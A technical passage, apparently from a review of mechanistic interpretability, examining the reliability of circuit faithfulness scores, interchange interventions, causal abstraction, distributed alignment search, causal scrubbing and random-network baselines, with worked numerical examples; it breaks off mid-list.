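A score that shifts with the method could still be useful if it reliably ranked better circuits above worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using KL divergence from the full model's output. They also measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer on 100 other prompts (or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer). They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure.

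The circuits came from four automated discovery methods and four tasks in pretrained models, including the indirect-object task. The table shows how often faithfulness preferred the worse circuit, with the average loss in percentage points when it did:

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
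| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling results are less alarming than they look. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with activations from three others, so a one-point loss is three runs out of 300. Chance could explain many of these reversals. KL divergence and answer agreement can also legitimately differ, because a small change in probabilities flips an answer only if the model's top two answers were almost equally probable.

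The results for zero ablation are harder to dismiss. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by swapping connections in and out of the published greater-than circuit. Zero ablation misranked 53% of the pairs of circuits, more than the 50% expected by chance, with an average loss of 26 points.

They suggest that ablation changes the inputs that the remaining components receive, and that this harms some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the model's original signals to both circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 cases, at least one combination reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

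This shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit looks better. How strongly it supports Geng and colleagues' explanation depends on how often the same search would also overturn a correct ranking. They point out that their measure of behavior also comes from ablated runs. The "worse" circuit matches the model's answers less well under resampling, but it isn't necessarily further from the model's real mechanism.

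### Two analysts, two circuits

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The European Union requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, so Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file. Each statement recorded whether the behavior was mainly in early, middle or late layers, and how widely the circuit was spread.

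Mahale varied seven choices in finding circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, including the discovery objective, the ablation, the score and the random seed, and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the score, the most influential choice, reduced this only to 59.4%. The most common statement, from 41% of combinations, was that the behavior is mainly in early layers, and the next, from 28%, was that it is in late layers.

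Some of the disagreement comes from circuits that should not be reported. A third of the combinations selected only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Comparing circuits of equal size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduced the disagreement to 27.1%. The figure for random circuits was 38.2%, so the discovery methods do better than chance, but only modestly.

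The circuits also differed greatly from each other, with a median overlap of 4% between pairs. Their agreement on which prompts they got right was little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, where accuracy reached 95%, so accurate circuits tended to fail on different prompts. Mahale studied one model and one task, so it is unclear how far these figures generalize.

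### The case for faithfulness scores

The best defense of these scores is that different ablations test different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains this with the indirect-object task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Mean ablation preserves that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names.

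Compiled transformers show that zero ablation and resampling can correctly give different circuits. In one such model, a connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three discovery methods had seemed to make mistakes on such models because earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, while the methods used resampling. When the definition and the methods used the same ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

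This defense covers the choice between zero and mean ablation well. It doesn't cover how many sentences are used to calculate an average, or whether to average before or after dividing, because nobody would say that changing these changes the task.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good, because pushing a network outside its usual activations should harm performance much more often than help. The researchers also confirmed that removing their circuits destroyed performance. They found it much harder to pass even part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

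The argument is reasonable for a circuit that must do everything itself, but ablation can clearly raise a circuit's score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one automatically discovered circuit for the indirect-object task scored 149% under mean ablation. A score close to 100% may therefore come from gains and losses that cancel, as may have happened with Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit. Checking individual prompts, including those the model gets wrong, would reveal this cancellation.

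Comparisons with random circuits provide firmer support. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 discovered circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every discovered circuit scored better than all 100. A high score is therefore good evidence that a circuit contains components that matter for the task under the stated ablation. A slightly higher score than another plausible circuit's is weak evidence that the circuit is better, unless the difference holds on new prompts and under other reasonable ablations.

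## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Faithfulness scores help show which components matter, but not what they compute, which interchange interventions test more directly. The researcher picks an intermediate variable of the program and the activations that supposedly store it, then sets both to their values from a different input. The researcher then checks whether the network's answer changes in the same way as the program's.

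### A sum with two possible routes

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Program S computes s = a + b and then adds c. Program R computes t = b + c and then adds a. Like insertion sort and merge sort, the two programs give the right answer on every input.

The researcher suspects that a group of neurons, X, stores the intermediate sum. They choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). They run the network on the source and record X, then run it on the base with X set to the recorded activations. The two programs predict different answers:

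| | Intermediate sum on the source | Answer on the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Program S | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Program R | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

If the network answers 12, R fails, although it passes on every ordinary input. This result refutes only the claim that X stores b + c. To reject R for the whole network, the researcher has to test the other places that could store b + c.

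The same test can be applied to program P. P's output is the same for every text, so if P is right, replacing head H's output with its output from another text will change nothing. If the network then answers with the name from the other text, P is wrong, no matter how much of H's attention it matches.

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Some networks contain a router that sends each input to one of K experts, which are alternative subnetworks. Suppose the router always picks the expert whose label matches the operation the input calls for. This match doesn't show that the expert performs the operation, because a path shared by all inputs could compute the answer while the experts contribute nothing. In that case, if a researcher forces the router to pick a random expert, the network still gives its original answer, which agrees with the chosen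 expert's label only 1/K of the time. With ten experts, the match falls from 100% on ordinary inputs to 10% under intervention.

### Translating and intervening in either order

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. It treats the network and the program as two causal models, one more detailed than the other. Let N be the network, A the program, and i an intervention on the network. The theory uses two translations: τ turns the network's activations into values of the program's variables, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the program. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the translations are exact if

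τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and then run the program. In the example, i sets X to its activations on (4, 5, 7), and ω(i) sets s to 9. Both sides give s = 9 and an answer of 12.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where the network stores each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version, therefore assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

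A program can match a network under every intervention and still leave out real structure. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) shows that this can happen when causal paths cancel. Suppose an input raises one neuron by 1 and lowers another by 1, and the program's variable is the sum of the two. The program correctly represents the input as having no effect on the variable, but it omits the separate effects on the two neurons, which later neurons might use separately.

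### Scoring a match that isn't perfect

Real networks almost never satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds for the final answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the program give the same output. An IIA below 100% can support a claim of approximate abstraction, which means that the program predicts the network's output after most interventions of the kind tested.

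The score needs a baseline. If a variable can only be "yes" or "no", about half of random swaps may replace its value with the same value. The program predicts no change for these swaps, so neurons that do nothing will get an IIA of about 50%. The researcher should therefore report a separate score for swaps that ought to change the answer.

Because IIA is an average, it can also hide failures on particular kinds of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by trying the swap in both directions between every pair of sampled inputs and linking two inputs if both swaps succeed. The resulting clusters separate the inputs that the program explains from those it doesn't.

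### Learning where a variable is stored

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also store other information. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained on a task from animal psychology, which is to determine whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. A natural program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. An earlier study found no separate groups of neurons for the two intermediate results, but it found both results after rotating the coordinates used to describe a layer's activations.

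The method behind that result, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the function that it learns an alignment map. For a chosen layer and a chosen number of coordinates, DAS works like this:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply the map to both sets of activations.
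2. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's.
3. Reverse the map to turn the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the map to make the program's predicted answer more likely, leaving the network's weights alone.

After many rounds of training, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. Training the map to produce the program's answers makes it easier for the map itself to perform the program's computation, as in the earlier example of a map that takes reciprocals.

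### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a network by making swaps that should leave its behavior unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. The hypothesis specifies which features of the input each activation depends on. The researcher replaces the activation with its value on a random input that shares those features.

Program S implies that X depends on the input only through a + b. To test this, a researcher can run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace X's activations with those from (0, 3, 9), since a + b is 3 for both inputs. If S is right, the output is still 6. If X stores b + c instead, the output becomes 1 + 12 = 13. A full test works backward from the output and resamples every activation in this way. Activations that are unimportant under the hypothesis can come from any input.

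The usual score compares three average losses:

loss recovered = (scrubbed − random) / (original − random)

The random loss is the network's loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. If the original loss is 1, the random loss is 5 and the scrubbed loss is 2, the hypothesis recovers 75%.

A vague hypothesis can score 100%. If it says that every activation depends on the entire input, it allows no swaps between different inputs, so nothing changes. More worryingly, false hypotheses can also do well:

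- Two omissions can cancel. If leaving out heads that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers, lowers the loss by 0.3, and leaving out a helpful component raises it by 0.3, the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss despite missing both.
- Ignoring a correlation can make the network look better. Suppose that its output contains two error terms that are always equal, either both +1 or both −1. The squared error is always 4. If the hypothesis treats the terms as independent, scrubbing draws them from separate inputs, so they cancel half the time and the average squared error is 2. This improvement can hide a mistake elsewhere.
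- The scrubbed network can make its errors on the wrong inputs. As with perplexity, the average loss doesn't reveal this.

Comparing outputs input by input would expose many of these failures. But it would also require the hypothesis to explain every quirk of the network, including noise unrelated to how the network performs the task.

### Certifying a score

Researchers estimate IIA and loss recovered from a sample, and they often watch the estimates while an experiment runs. This can tempt them to stop when the estimates look favorable. Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, is designed to prevent that.

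The claim is about the true mean of a score Y that ranges from 0 to 1, taken over the stated distributions of inputs and interventions. For IIA, Y is 1 if the network and the explanation agree after an intervention and 0 otherwise.

If the researcher fixes the number of interventions n in advance, a simple interval for the mean is the sample average plus or minus √[ln(2/α) / (2n)]. For n = 2,000 and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.030. To stay valid however often the researcher checks the results, the interval must allow for errors at every sample size. One way is to assign sample size n an amount 6α/(π²n²) of the total error probability α. These amounts add up to α, and the margin after 2,000 interventions widens to 0.070.

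A method based on betting gives narrower intervals. For each candidate value m of the true mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each result Y, choosing the stake λ before seeing Y. If m is the true mean, every bet is fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The researcher rules out each m for which the gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. The interval shrinks quickly when scores vary little. The researcher can certify a threshold, such as 0.90, as soon as the lower end of the interval reaches it.

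Asiaee tested this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each abstraction kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and each intervention swapped some of the kept units' activations between two images:

| How the abstraction was made | Each unit swapped with 10% probability | Each unit swapped with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
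| Merge units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With mild swaps, the best abstraction was certified at 0.90 after 64 tests; with severe swaps, none was. The random abstraction's 0.954 is a reason for caution. When 90% of the activations still come from the original image, the test is close to an ordinary comparison of predictions, and a random half of the units is enough to do well.

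Asiaee also certified circuits for the indirect-object task, scoring each by how much of the original logit difference it restored. A circuit of three name-mover heads averaged 0.964 and was certified at 0.95 after 840 tests. A 13-head circuit averaged 0.972 and was certified at 0.95 after 357 tests. Both certificates can be correct because each covers only how much the circuit restores, not which circuit is the better account of the mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges this, distinguishing between estimating a causal quantity and finding the right causal structure.

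The method also lets researchers sample likely failures more often and then reweight the results so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution. In Asiaee's experiments, the best version of this strategy needed a median of 118 tests to show that one abstraction's fidelity was below 0.70, compared with 88 for plain random sampling. It was slower still for certifying high fidelity.

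### The triviality objection

A certificate takes the alignment map for granted, and the most serious objection to causal abstraction is about that map. It goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1988 about what it means for a physical object to run a program. An automaton is a simple machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's argument has three premises:

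1. An object implements an automaton if some mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states makes them follow one another in the right order.
2. Any collection of physical states may count as one state of the automaton.
3. An ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.

If the automaton goes through states A, B, A and B in four seconds, we can label the rock's physical states in the first and third seconds "A" and those in the second and fourth "B". By the first premise, the rock has then implemented the automaton. The same method works for any other sequence.

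David Chalmers replied that the first two premises require too little of an implementation. He argued that implementation should also cover what would have happened if the machine had been in a different state, while the rock's mapping describes only the sequence that occurred. He also divided the automaton's state into parts and required each part to have its own counterpart in the object, with the counterparts affecting one another as the automaton's parts do. An interchange intervention tests both requirements by changing one part and checking the consequences.

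This defeats the rock, but not the general worry. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a network can pass every interchange intervention for any program that solves its task. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
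3. From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the program's variables a place, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. By premise 2, the activations identify the input, so the map can compute the value of the program's variable and store it in one coordinate, keeping everything else in the other coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map must turn the new combination of coordinates back into activations. Premise 3 guarantees that some activations lead to the program's answer, so the inverse map can choose those, which means the map itself is carrying out the program's computation.

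The sum shows why premise 2 matters. Suppose a layer stores only a + b and c. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) then produce identical activations. After a swap that sets t to 12, program R predicts 13 for the first input and 14 for the second. No map can produce both results from the same activations, so R fails. If the layer also carries copies of a and b, a flexible enough map can make R pass, even though the network never adds b and c first.

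Sutter and colleagues argue that most of the premises are realistic. They prove that premise 2 almost surely holds for transformers with random weights if rounding is ignored. Premise 3 can fail in principle, because a final layer may be unable to make certain tokens the most likely output.

Their experiments suggest that premise 5 isn't necessary in practice. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in an untrained network. On the indirect-object task, where the program only checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly, flexible maps reached 100% in untrained Pythia language models.

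The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that DAS will find it. One program for the two-pair task copies the whole first object to an intermediate variable and does all its comparisons afterward. Its IIA stayed at about 50% even with the flexible map, which Sutter and colleagues think is because the map they trained was too small.

### Does a linear map solve the problem?

The most common defense is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Researchers have often found that networks store variables as directions in activation space, and later layers can easily read a variable stored this way. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA only after training, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. But the linear maps'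 IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too may have learned part of the task.

Allowing only linear maps can also lead researchers to reject a program that the network does implement. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in nested layers, like an onion, with each symbol's position given by its scale. A linear map can't separate those variables, so a low IIA may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong kind of map.

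The restriction faces a further problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping a single direction can create a causal path that the network doesn't normally use. Let h_A and h_B be activations on two prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. Swapping v from A into B gives

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Now suppose that v = (u + w)/√2, where u and w are at right angles. Direction u differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. Direction w can change the answer, but has the same value on both prompts. The swap then adds

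½(u·h_A − u·h_B)(u + w)

so half of the difference along u ends up along w. If u is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, the swap raises w by 1, which may be enough to change the answer. A researcher would conclude that v stores the variable, although neither of its parts both carries the information and affects the output.

Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to store the position of a name in the indirect-object task, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They found another direction for name position in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and this one passed further checks. They also argue that this illusion helps explain why engineers can change a "fact" in a language model by editing weights that don't store it.

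In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs push them, so a genuine representation will usually have some part that the next layer ignores. They conclude that finding such a part doesn't prove an illusion. They also point out that the directions found in MLP layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right, and they call this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had used a measure based on logit difference, which counts partial shifts that don't change the answer.

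Wu and colleagues illustrate their first point with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is the sum of those values weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output, so it should count as a genuine representation. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the output ignores and measures how much of the effect remains. They calculate that only 20% remains for the third unit, which would make it an illusion.

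However, that figure comes from swapping along a direction shorter than 1. If the researcher rescales the direction to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the whole effect remains. The same is true of the direction that mixes the first two units, which Makelov and colleagues would call illusory. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does. So this network supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones, but not their explanation of why. Because the network has only one output, only one direction matters, and the result is weak evidence about larger networks.

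The dispute is partly about what counts as genuine. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for combinations that make no sense, so that their argument doesn't rely on directions the model ignores. They start with a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The model also distinguishes "man" from "woman", which should not affect whether the next verb is "is" or "are". They prove that if one direction separates inputs by gender, another controls the verb, and the groups are far enough apart, an invertible linear map can connect the two directions. The model then appears to implement the absurd program "if the subject is female, use a plural verb". They prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

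In Pythia 1B, swapping gender changed the verb's number under a map made of a rotation followed by a linear step on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but worked much less well, so restricting the map to rotations helps.

Their second case is more troubling because the program is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B can add two-digit numbers, and a researcher might propose that it stores whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 = 91, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should then give 81. The slightly more flexible map often produced this result, but removing the two-dimensional subspace it used only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. With a similar map, the researchers could even make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the removal, but together these results are good evidence that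 the map connected the carry signal to a way of changing the answer, when the model itself doesn't connect them.

### Checking the map outside its training data

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can implement a program even if the map between them is complicated, but they argue that not every such claim explains much. Their example uses two circuits for the task with two pairs. The first circuit checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The second stores whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Comparing that stored value with the final answer shows whether the second pair matches, so a simple translation turns the second circuit into the first. Both circuits give the same answers, and under that translation both implement the same program.

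They say that a good explanation should predict generalization to new inputs, while a contrived map gives little reason to expect it. Suppose that a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair separately, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow.

Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments support this defense. On the indirect-object task, the flexible map's IIA was nearly perfect when the test sentences used the same names as the training sentences, but low when they used different ones. A researcher should therefore hold out whole categories, such as names or sentence templates, rather than just random pairs of inputs.

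Testing on new inputs of the same kind won't reveal every bad map. The map from gender to verb number worked on held-out sentences because the two directions it connected were present in those sentences too. The researchers found the problem by moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording the model's answers. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural ones. For gender, both groups lay in the region where the model's answer stayed the same, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. A researcher who reports a high IIA can run the same check and also report how much performance falls after ablating the subspace.

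Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without describing how they work or aligning a program with them. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the two networks' internal representations are about as similar to each other as to those of their own variants. A score of 1 means that the networks can't be distinguished by this similarity, and a score of 0 means that they always can.

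They tried this on networks built to detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six known programs. The average score was 0.01 between networks that sort the numbers and networks that count them, and 0.43 between networks that sort in different ways, so the test separates broad strategies better than close variants. A researcher could use it to compare a trained network with one built to run the proposed program. The result would still depend on whether the researcher had found the right circuit, and on a similarity measure that allows only linear maps.

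## Random networks, selected programs and rival explanations

A high IIA, a high overlap or a passed equivalence test supports a program only if a false program would probably have done worse. A false program can do well because the method finds a match in almost any network, because the researcher tried many programs and kept one that matched by chance, or because the test can't distinguish the program from a rival.

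### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard analysis methods of the time, they found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had run many separate tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some results were significant by chance.

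*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, they found the directions along which the activations varied most, and correlated the activations along each direction with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on a layer's activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

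The correlations are probably flukes that a correction for multiple tests would remove. The probe's success is probably real, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with words like "terrible". But that success doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

To avoid this mistake, the researcher can compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. They randomize the weights B times, apply the whole interpretability method to each random network, and calculate

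p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, and would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. It is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The same researchers ran this test with 100 random networks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. This doesn't show that training made no difference, and the gap widened in later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

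A third experiment tested whether a probe could predict latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations for place names. The model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, gave an R² of about 0.45. Sending these embeddings through random layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than the random ones. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings, and anyone looking only at the probe's score would have wrongly attributed it to the layers.

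Random weights are only one possible comparison. Each of the following rules out a different explanation if the original result is clearly better:

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Randomize all the weights | The network's design and the input text produce the match without any training |
| Keep the embeddings and randomize the layers | The embeddings already contain the information |
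| Randomize one block of layers | The match doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Rotate the activations at random | Any set of coordinates would match as well as the network's own neurons |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | The match appeared earlier in training, before the network learned the behavior |
| Shuffle the labels | The method is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels |

The comparison has to suit the claim. For example, rotating the activations is useful only for claims about particular neurons, because a linear probe does about equally well after the rotation.

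Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model explained each feature and used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the tokens that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

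The explanations of the random networks' features may have been correct. Those features tended to respond to one token or a few, which is easy to describe correctly, whereas the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are as well as how well their explanations score. A correct description of a feature can describe the input text rather than anything the network learned.

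### When random components are too easy to beat

Researchers often compare the part of a trained network they are studying with randomly chosen parts of the same network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how this comparison can mislead. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that mattered for questions about capital cities. Zero-ablating them lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Ablating the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on new ones.

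These results don't show that the neurons store facts about capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, like P's output, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital such as Paris. The comparison with random neurons had ruled out the idea that any 12 neurons would do, but only the swap between questions tested what the selected neurons contributed.

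A random baseline can also be unfairly hard to beat. Mahale's discovered circuits led to more consistent statements than random circuits of equal size, but they appeared less consistent when Mahale pooled all sizes. Two discovered circuits then led to different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for two random ones. Pooling favored the random circuits because those with 1,000 or more connections touch all of the model's components, so large random circuits always led to the same statement.

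For head H, a comparison with random networks would be too easy to pass. A randomly initialized head usually spreads its attention almost evenly. With 100 tokens, P's overlap with such a head is about 0.005, so an overlap of 0.90 with H would pass the test however many random networks the researcher used. Passing is good evidence that H learned to attend to the first token, but it is no evidence against a program that also describes the other 5%.

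### Keeping the best of a thousand programs

If a researcher tries many programs and reports the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high. Suppose that every program in a library has a true average overlap of 0.50 with a head, and that overlap varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.20. On 25 stories, each program's score has a standard error of 0.04. The highest of 1,000 independent scores is on average 3.24 standard errors too high:

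| Programs tried | Expected top score, 25 stories | Expected top score, 400 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Real scores are correlated because most programs do badly on the same difficult stories, which makes the inflation smaller. On new stories, the winning program's expected score is 0.50 again.

Hayes and colleagues used overlap both to choose each head's program from the whole library and to report how well it fit. In TinyLlama, the chosen program had been written for another head 99.9% of the time, and choosing this way raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67. Luck can't explain most of that gain, so many of the chosen programs fit better than the ones written for the head. If all 704 programs were equally good, a gain of 0.39 by luck would require overlap to vary between stories with a standard deviation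 of about 0.6, even with only 25 stories. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

Such a fit is harder to interpret. If many heads attend mainly to the first token, one generic program will fit them all, and its success is little evidence about what any one of them does. The replacement results are a useful check because the programs were selected by overlap alone. Hayes and colleagues report that in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the same heads did, at every replacement level they tested. In TinyLlama there was no difference until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. On the question sets, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. Steady accuracy up to those points is therefore little evidence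 for or against the programs, though the perplexity results do favor them in GPT-2.

Selection also creates false positives in equivalence tests. If 1,000 programs all change the logit difference by exactly the margin, about 50 of them will pass TOST at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is to choose the best program on one set of prompts and test it on another. The second test covers only one program, so its error rate is still 5%.

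A researcher who wants to report every program that passes can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (giving 0.00005 for 1,000 programs). For a program with no average effect, this raises the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.10 only from 215 to about 670. The correction is much more demanding for a comparison with random networks. The smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.00005 would take 19,999 networks.

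When researchers screen thousands of features, they may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they report. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, which are decoys that correlate with the other features as the real ones do but have no connection of their own to the label. The method keeps a feature only if it is sufficiently more useful than its decoy. The paper suggests that researchers could then report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated experiments, so any one list could contain more false discoveries. Even a true discovery shows only that the feature is relevant to the label, and the explanation of the feature may still be wrong. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) encourages statisticians to develop similar methods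 for testing circuits.

Researchers can also search a library of programs written without any data from H, such as one written for the heads of a different model, for the best match to H. If that match reaches an overlap of 0.88 on new text, a score of 0.90 for H's own program is only weak evidence that the program describes something specific to H.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

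Neither comparing with random networks nor correcting for multiple tests deals with rival explanations that truly match equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) counted such rivals in a network small enough to examine completely. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They began with the usual approach of finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation.

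One reason a circuit can have so many interpretations is that a neuron's activation is a continuous number, and the researcher has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. If every value above 0.4 counts as 1, the neuron computes "or", but if only values above 1 do, it computes "and". The researcher can then interpret later neurons to fit either choice.

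They also tried the opposite approach, proposing an algorithm and searching for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if at least one is but not both. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and outputs 1 if either is true. The search found 159 perfect mappings between the network and candidate algorithms, and two incompatible algorithms each reached an IIA of 1.

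These algorithms passed without the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues used to prove that almost any program can pass. More data couldn't separate the circuits, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every circuit was right on all of them.

### Why more data doesn't help

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by describing an interpretability task as a combination of three choices:

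- the queries, which are the questions about the network that an explanation must answer, and how often each comes up;
- the admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all short programs;
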